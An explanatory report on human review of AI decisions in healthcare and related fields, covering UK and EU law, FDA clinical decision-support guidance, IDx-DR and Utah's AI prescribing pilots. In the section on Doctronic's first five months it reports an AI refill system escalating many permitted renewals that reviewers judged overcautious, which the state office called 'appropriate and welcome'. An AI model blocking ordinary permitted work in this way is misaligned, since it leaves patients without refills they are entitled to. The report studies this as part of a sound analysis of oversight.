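# Human review of AI decisions in healthcare, finance, law and software platforms

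## What autonomy and human review mean in practice

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks what an AI system has decided or proposes to decide. Clinics, insurers, banks, law firms, social networks and software companies now use these systems for work that leads to actions such as renewing a prescription, refusing a loan, filing a court document, deleting a post or changing a program. The fields differ on which of these actions a person must check, when they must check them, and what training they need.

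A system's autonomy is how far its output takes effect without a person approving it. Engineers have long graded machines this way, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Autonomy is different from ability, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. A simple program that runs calculations all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable system that must consult its user before every action. The paper's scale is based on the role left to the user, from an "operator" who directs everything to an "observer" who can only monitor.

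### One refill request, five arrangements

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years asks an online clinic for another 90 days' supply. An AI system checks his record, which shows normal blood pressure and a normal kidney test, and rates the refill as safe. But the refill should wait for a blood test, because a heart specialist started him on spironolactone a month ago, and the two drugs together can raise the potassium in his blood to a dangerous level. The system missed the new drug because it is mentioned only in a scanned letter that the system did not read.

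If the system only advises, the doctor sees its note and then writes the prescription herself or declines to. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until she acts. Because the decision is hers from the start, she has some reason to read the letters.

Under prior review, the system drafts the prescription and the doctor checks it before it goes out. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate, because without it there is no prescription. A clinic that holds the day's drafts until evening for the doctor to check in one batch still practises prior review, however many hours have passed, because she can stop each one before it takes effect. Under a veto, the drafts go out at six o'clock unless she objects, so they all go out if she checks none of them. Baum and Laux treat the move from approval to veto as a change in kind, from gate to switch, although a widely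 used scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps.

Under retrospective review, the prescription goes to the pharmacy at once and the doctor reads it the next day, when she may find the letter. Baum and Laux point out that this check corrects the system's future behaviour but doesn't change the decision already made. How much that matters depends on whether someone can still undo the result. For example, a phone call can stop a patient from taking his second tablet, but it can't reverse an operation.

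Sample review means that the doctor reads only a share of the refills, say one in twenty, so there is a 95% chance that nobody looks at this one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system does worse for some groups than for others. It recommends checking more of the risky or low-confidence cases. That advice is sensible, but it would not help here because the system had no information about the letter and was therefore confident.

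The last arrangement is review on request, in which a person looks only if the patient complains. If the system had refused the refill, the patient would have known and could have objected. He has no obvious reason to object to a mistaken approval, because he gets his refill and high potassium often causes no symptoms until it is serious. Review on request therefore guards against adverse decisions (those that go against the person concerned) much better than it guards against mistakes in the person's favour.

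Much of the literature classifies human oversight by the person's position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall performance. Approving each output is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Reviewing aggregate performance can handle high volume but detects harm to individuals late. The survey recommends combining these controls, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

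The choice also has legal consequences. In the United Kingdom, the main privacy statute, the UK GDPR, has special rules for significant decisions taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the statute, interprets these rules in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, a person must be meaningfully involved in every decision before the organisation applies it. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. In one of its examples, the ICO finds no meaningful involvement when a bank raises credit limits by algorithm and has someone look only if a customer objects. On this reading, the refill is still an automated decision under retrospective review, sample review or review on request.

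On 5 February 2026, UK law on automated decisions moved from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome, so an organisation that automates decisions must offer human review on request. To automate a refill, which relies on health data, the clinic would also need either the patient's explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest.

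### Automation bias and nominal review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A doctor who sees "safe to refill" at the top of the screen is less likely to open a scanned letter in the patient's record than one who sees the record without a suggestion.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, names automation bias and requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it (European Commission, *Article 14*). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that a duty focused on the makers does not adequately address design and working context, which also cause the bias.

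Nominal review is sign-off by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Poland's public employment service had this kind of review between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

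A person can start approving a tool's output without really reviewing it, even when nobody has told them to. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on hiring tools, describes a manager trained to review every candidate's score. The manager reads the "green" candidates carefully, but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, so the same manager using the same tool made a human decision about some applicants but not others. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, adds that fluent output, like overload, encourages people to approve without real review.

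Commentators disagree about whether a law that requires only some human involvement can prevent rubber-stamping. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux think a perfunctory approval could satisfy that wording, but the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* argues that a nominal review is unlikely to be enough. The UK statute includes the word "meaningful", which rules out nominal review in principle, but whether a particular review was meaningful must still be shown case by case.

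It is hard to prove from agreement figures that reviewers exercise their own judgement. Concordance is the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the system. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, 95% of the time. That figure could mean that officers judged every case carefully and nearly always found the tool right, or that they followed it without examining the cases. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as reviewers' judgements recorded before they see the system's answer, or tests with planted errors like those researchers have run on radiologists and other professionals.

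### Reviewing a decision and reviewing the system

A doctor who approves refills decides whether a particular patient should have a drug today. Someone who reviews the system might examine the last ten thousand refills to see how many went to patients on an interacting drug and whether patients with scanned records fared worse. A doctor working through cases one at a time would probably never see that kind of pattern, but finding it later doesn't help a patient who already has the tablets.

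In the framework from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the task and the AI system that performs it form one layer, and the people who monitor and intervene form another around it. In a low-stakes example from *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors periodically read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. Because the students have already received those answers, the tutors' corrections can only improve later ones.

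People can also start reviewing a system before it makes any decisions. The clinic might bar the software from renewing anything for a pregnant patient, then check the results each month and tighten or loosen the limits. Baum and Laux treat this as a distinct form of control that may still work when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow. In the ICO's view, it doesn't legally replace checking individual cases, because designing a system is not meaningful involvement in the decisions it later makes. The reviewers' work also needs checking, and the EDPS wants outside audits to cover how far staff depend on the system's output, whether they have time to intervene, and whether their employer welcomes disagreement.

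### Four questions for every case

The review threshold determines which decisions a person reviews. It may be a type of decision (any change of dose), a risk level (poor kidney function) or a count of cases (the first few hundred refills). A hard stop is a stricter condition under which the system must not decide and must pass the case to a person, which is called escalation. The EDPS cautions against assuming that a system will detect when it can't handle a case, since even one that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over. Hard stops therefore have to be explicit. For example, a rule that no refill goes through while the record contains an unread document would have caught the spironolactone.

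Some rules on human review specify who is qualified to do it. Under the ICO's draft, a reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to alter the decision. California's privacy rules, as the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes them, similarly require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. Neither test names a profession, but sector rules often do. Some also set the number of reviewers. For certain biometric identification systems, the AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

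An audit log records what the system received, produced and did, and who approved it. The ICO asks organisations to record how the human took part, which a log of the software alone would not include.

What explanation is owed, and to whom? There are at least three audiences, and they need different things.

### Explanations and logs

A doctor reviewing an AI output needs help deciding whether to trust that particular output. A line reading "one document not read" helps her more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that explanation tools tend to describe a system's routine behaviour and may not expose its limits in unusual cases. It adds that a tidy explanation can make professionals more willing to accept a wrong answer.

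The patient needs enough information to understand the decision and challenge it. If the system had refused him, a useful explanation would have been that his last kidney test was fourteen months old and that a new one would change the result. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation because it states what would have changed the decision.

A regulator or a court asks whether the clinic tested the system, which version was running, how often doctors overrode it, and whether the clinic followed its own rules on the day of the decision. Explainability is the degree to which the grounds for an output can be stated in a way that lets a given audience check or contest it, so it varies with the audience. A clinic could satisfy an inspector with extensive test results and still be unable to tell the patient why they were refused.

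A log of what happened is also different from an explanation of why it happened. The log for this refill might show that the request arrived at 9:02, that the system read the medication list and two test results, that it recommended approval, and that the doctor approved four seconds after opening the file. Those four seconds are good evidence that the review was nominal, and the list of what the system read shows that it did not read the letter. The log does not show why the system judged the refill safe. If the system is a simple set of rules, the reasons are the rules that applied. For a large neural network, analysts have to use techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input pushed the result one way or the other. The resulting explanation is a reconstruction and can be wrong while sounding reasonable, so an investigator who has no log to check it against has little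 evidence of what happened.

### Regulated and unregulated decisions

A decision is regulated when a licensing requirement, a statute or a professional duty applies to it. A prescription refill is regulated because only certain people may prescribe. A decision is unregulated when only contract, general liability and company policy govern it. For example, if a clinic lets an AI system rearrange the menus on its website, the clinic's managers decide whether anyone checks the change first.

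A company may have to involve humans in some decisions but not in others. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human intervention. The decisions fell under the GDPR because drivers lost their income while blocked. Uber disputes the finding and plans to appeal. It told Reuters, for *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The GDPR has no comparable rule on who must approve a change to the layout of Uber's app.

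General law still applies to many decisions that no sector regulator supervises. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that complete tasks and use tools with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent could do with personal data. A company using an agent for an otherwise unregulated task would have to meet that expectation once the agent handles personal data.

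## Medical software: when it may advise and when it may decide

In the United States, a company can sell software that advises doctors on treatment without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the software reads a scan or makes a diagnosis by itself, it is a medical device, and the maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. This boundary comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some "clinical decision support" from the legal definition of a device. One condition is that the professional must be able to check the grounds for the software's advice, so whether the FDA reviews a product can depend on whether its advice is explainable.

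### The four criteria

Decision support is exempt only if it meets four criteria. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, the agency interprets them as follows:

1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing. It may use a single blood glucose result, but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
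2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement. Software that advises patients or their carers fails.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

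The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also show the professional what is unknown about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. In the refill case, a line reading "one document not read" would do this. The FDA expects an adequate explanation even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

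The criterion concerns what the maker intends and makes possible, and does not require a doctor to open the explanation. Software could still be exempt in a hospital whose doctors accept every suggestion without reviewing it, because the exemption requires only that they be able to review suggestions first. Whether they do depends on the hospital and on their professional duties.

### Two ranked lists of treatments

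Two of the FDA's examples describe software that does almost the same job, but the FDA treats only one as a device. In the other, the software gives a cancer doctor a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. It shows the doctor which details it used, how the developers chose the studies, the full study reports and a short summary of each study's strength. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the warnings from the drugs' labels. The decision is not urgent, and the FDA does not treat this software as a device.

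The other product gives a professional a ranked list of treatments for depression. Like the first, it draws on a database of clinical studies, discloses what it took from the patient's record, and is used for a decision that is not urgent. But it does not provide the full study reports, identify the closest matches to the patient, or show the label warnings. The FDA classes it as a device because the professional can't independently review the basis of the list.

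The danger of the treatments does not explain the different results, since chemotherapy is not the safer of the two. The maker of the depression software could probably get the other result by disclosing more, without changing any of the software's recommendations.

Disclosure is harder when software has learned its rules from data. In another FDA example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. It uses the written findings, not the image, and nobody has to act at once. It is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. For a large neural network, it may only be possible to estimate the most influential variables after the fact. The guidance does not settle whether such an estimate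 would be enough, and the law firm Covington (2026) points out that it does not address AI at all. That leaves open the status of chatbots for clinicians and of AI-generated prescription renewals, which Utah has begun to allow under state waivers.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 version. The current text is a reissue from 29 January, with a minor correction that deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages.

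The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software that offered one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. As Covington notes, developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, it will exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analysed laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would oversee it.

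The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), says that single-recommendation software can be "non-device". The FDA, however, leaves its interpretation of the statute in place and promises only not to enforce it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that developers get the same outcome either way, but that the FDA can still change its mind. The FDA also has not explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

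The 2022 guidance also excluded risk scores from the exemption, but the FDA now extends enforcement discretion to some, such as a score for future heart disease based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still oversees a score that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the line falls between those two examples. They generally welcome a lighter approach to low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly.

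The FDA also relaxed what it expects of explanations. A summary of the general approach may now be enough, with detail that suits the user and the most relevant information first. Users are more likely to read a short explanation, and it helps companies protect their methods, but it gives a sceptical doctor less to check.

### Urgent decisions and the time to check

According to the FDA, automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (errors of omission). It reasons that the bias is stronger in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth criterion, even if it explains its advice well. A program that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts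 a nurse is a device. So is one that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre.

In 2022 the FDA placed urgency under the third criterion, which concerns recommendations. It has since moved urgency out of that criterion, but Covington sees little practical effect from the change and notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

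Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. That paper is weak support, but researchers have since tested automation bias directly on clinicians, so the concern does not depend on it.

A more serious difficulty is that clinicians may lack time even when a decision is not urgent. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA stipulates that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read the full reports of several clinical studies, yet the FDA would treat the explanation as adequate because she could have read them.

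The FDA only partly addresses this. It advises makers to avoid information overload and says some may need to test whether users can understand the explanation. It does not ask them to measure how long clinicians spend on a recommendation in ordinary work, or how often they catch a wrong one. The agency also did not invite public comment before issuing the revision. Doing so would have given critics an opportunity to raise the point and the FDA a reason to reply.

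### IDx-DR, a device that decides

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find it early. IDx-DR, which the company Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, screens for it in ordinary clinics. A member of staff photographs both eyes. Without a specialist reading the images first, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

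The software analyses images, so it could not qualify as exempt decision support. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, published the pivotal trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary-care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography operated the camera after four hours of training. For comparison, experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more extensive photographs and scans of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The main analysis covered the 819 participants with usable results from both the software and the experts.

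The software detected 87.2% of the cases of more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity), missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without it (its specificity). It could give a result for 96.1% of participants. Both accuracy figures exceeded the trial's goals of 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below the goal. The trial compared an early version of the software with expert graders and did not test whether patients who used it kept more of their sight.

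The original authorisation covered only adults of 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it required a particular camera. The FDA advised against using the software for pregnant patients, because the disease can progress quickly in pregnancy, and for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters. Earlier laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye also ruled a patient out. Clinic staff have to apply these exclusions, because a retinal photograph does not show, for example, whether a patient is pregnant. The software does not screen for other eye diseases such as glaucoma, so a negative result can't replace a full eye examination.

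The company has accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do both. The FDA's authorisation does not allocate liability, so this arrangement depends on the company's commitment. A clinic could still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as screening an excluded patient or losing a referral.

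### What has followed IDx-DR

The FDA has since authorised other autonomous systems for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024 it cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. The same year, Risa Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of autonomous screening in 164 people aged 8 to 21, younger than the original authorisation allowed. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Much of that gain probably comes from screening patients while they are already at the clinic. The trial provides evidence that the system improves access, but little evidence about its accuracy.

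Autonomy has spread more slowly to generative AI, which produces text or images. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI. In December 2025 the agency cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA also gave "breakthrough" status to at least two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. That status is meant to speed development and review, but it is not permission to sell.

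In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should assess such products. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid with two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, through directing someone towards an action and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. The second axis is the harm an incorrect output could cause. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

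The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Independent clinicians could, for example, review a sample of real outputs. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper is not guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not help developers determine whether their software is a device.

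### Records of changes to the software

Under the FDA's quality rules, a device maker must record what changed in a design, who reviewed and approved the change, and how the maker verified that the new version works. If the maker concludes that a change does not need a new FDA submission, the agency expects it to document why. For retinal diagnostic software such as IDx-DR, the maker must also have a protocol describing how large a technical change must be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

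A maker can ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, but must document that it followed the plan.

Generative AI complicates this because a device may depend on another company's model, which the supplier might update at a time the device maker does not control. According to Mondaq, changes such as those to prompts, safety filters and information retrieval could alter how a device behaves. Lenz identifies a further gap in the quality rules, which require new verification when the design changes, although performance can drift without any distinct change. A complete list of versions would not reveal such drift, so the maker also needs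 regular test results.

These duties do not apply to exempt decision support, because it is not a device. The clinic needs its own audit log for either kind of software, because the maker's change records do not cover individual patients.

### Medicare's payment proposal

Permission to sell software does not guarantee that anyone will pay for it. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's) defines it as clinical software that analyses patient data with algorithms to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. This definition covers both software that advises and software that decides.

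CMS proposed an interim arrangement for hospital outpatient care in 2027. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that it would place 36 billing codes in the category and move 21 of them into temporary payment groups at roughly their 2026 rates. A new label, "O1", would mark the software for separate payment, and the rate would not fall when a hospital billed for another service at the same time. Many AI vendors support this approach. MedPAC, the independent body that advises Congress on Medicare, has cautioned against paying for software separately. In an article reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center argued that the proposal would not expand payment for AI.

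CMS released the final outpatient rule in early November 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) lists surgery, imaging, drug payments and requirements for hospital departments as the key developments. The list does not include the software category, so it does not show whether CMS adopted, changed or dropped the proposal.

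## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: removing doctors' review in stages

The FDA regulates medical software as a product, but the states decide who may prescribe drugs. Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription. Since October 2025 it has signed agreements that let a few companies' AI systems do this instead. Doctors check every prescription at first, then fewer if the results are good.

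### What the state agrees not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it offer companies "regulatory mitigation", which is temporary relief from a state rule that blocks an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

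Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed the first of the prescribing agreements in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, allows the company's AI to authorise a pharmacist to refill a Utah resident's existing prescription. If Doctronic keeps to the terms, the division will not act against it for unlicensed practice or for breaking certain telehealth rules. The division also will not discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a refill and has no direct contact with the patient.

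The relief covers only enforcement by the licensing division. An injured patient can still sue, other state agencies can still act, and privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. Federal law still applies too, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes about the newer agreements. For example, Nolla Health's acne app analyses photographs, which puts it outside the federal exemption for decision support, and Utah can't change that. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months unless the office extends it, and the office can end it at any time.

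### How a Doctronic refill works

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software checks that the names match, reads the drug and dose, and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then approves the refill or escalates the case.

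The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a refill came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong.

The approved list has about 190 drugs. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes lisinopril, metformin and the diuretic furosemide, and doctors commonly order blood tests for patients who take them. The memo proposes that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, or on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, should have current test results on file. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital,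 a sedative used in some headache pills.

For the man on lisinopril in the earlier example, the Surescripts search would probably have found the spironolactone, because a pharmacy had dispensed it. It would not have shown his potassium level, which would be in his medical record. The office considered barring renewals unless Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit. It decided against this, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of those options and that it record the reason when they decline.

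### The stages for each company

Under the signed agreement, doctors review Doctronic's renewals in three stages. They review every renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it reaches the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. Two published accounts describe the stages differently. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, writes that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts a 10% sample in the second stage.

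The office later changed the first stage. Each group of medications now advances separately, with the office's approval, after patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. "250 per class" is therefore roughly right for the amended agreement, though it was wrong for the original. The 10% sample belongs to the third stage. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 refills in advance.

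Legion Health renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants. The pilot excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new prescriptions and dose changes, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Automated renewal stops if a patient is suicidal, has severe side effects, shows signs of mania, is pregnant or asks for a human.

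Nolla Health went further in October 2026, when its app began issuing initial prescriptions. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and chooses among eight creams and gels, but it can't prescribe pills. It won't prescribe to patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or to those who have severe acne or a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
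|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Sample review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Concordance needed to advance | Measured, but no figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

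In Nolla's first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla's patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, put the second stage at about 500 patients, which may include the first 100.

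All three companies report to the office every month. Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, how often the doctor agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and its AI may then prescribe only with a doctor's prior approval.

Reviewers can also inspect Doctronic's log of every decision point in its system. Before the chat begins, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how their data will be used and where they can complain. The required disclosures don't include the reasons for a refusal, and the agreement releases Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to make a medical record available to the patient.

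### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when doctors still checked every renewal in advance. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Reviewers considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

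Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals, including about two that neither doctor supported. It escalated the other 28, and the reviewers thought about nine of those escalations were unnecessary. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system but added that reducing it safely would eventually improve access.

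The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error. If the 97% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true share that neither doctor would support could be nearly 8%, or about 4% if it came from 1,000.

The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favor. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 91% that the first approved. Nolla must have two doctors read every case, which would avoid this problem. A 97% approval rate would meet Nolla's threshold but not Legion's, and 91% would meet neither.

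In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah defended the lower figure by saying that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, doctors found the AI's recommendations about as acceptable as a colleague's. But if two doctors judging independently agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a doctor who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be deferring to it. A 98% result from Legion wouldn't necessarily mean that, because psychiatric refills could be more clear-cut than those on Doctronic's long list.

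Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months into the pilot. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it.

### What a few hundred cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 refills and find no serious errors. If each refill independently has probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The result therefore rules out error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but it is compatible with 12 serious errors in every 1,000 refills. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper bound. After 1,250 cases with no serious error, the bound is about 0.24%.

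The calculation assumes that the reviewers would notice every serious error, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the software stays the same. The office concedes that it doesn't know how the people who choose to use Doctronic differ from other patients. Cases reviewed before a software change are evidence about a different version, and Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious escalations.

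An average can also hide a dangerous problem with a single drug. Under the original agreement, 250 patients renewing one drug each would have supplied an average of fewer than two cases for each of the 190 drugs on the list, so a fault that affected only one drug could easily have gone unnoticed. The amended rule makes this less likely, although a group may still contain drugs that few patients renew.

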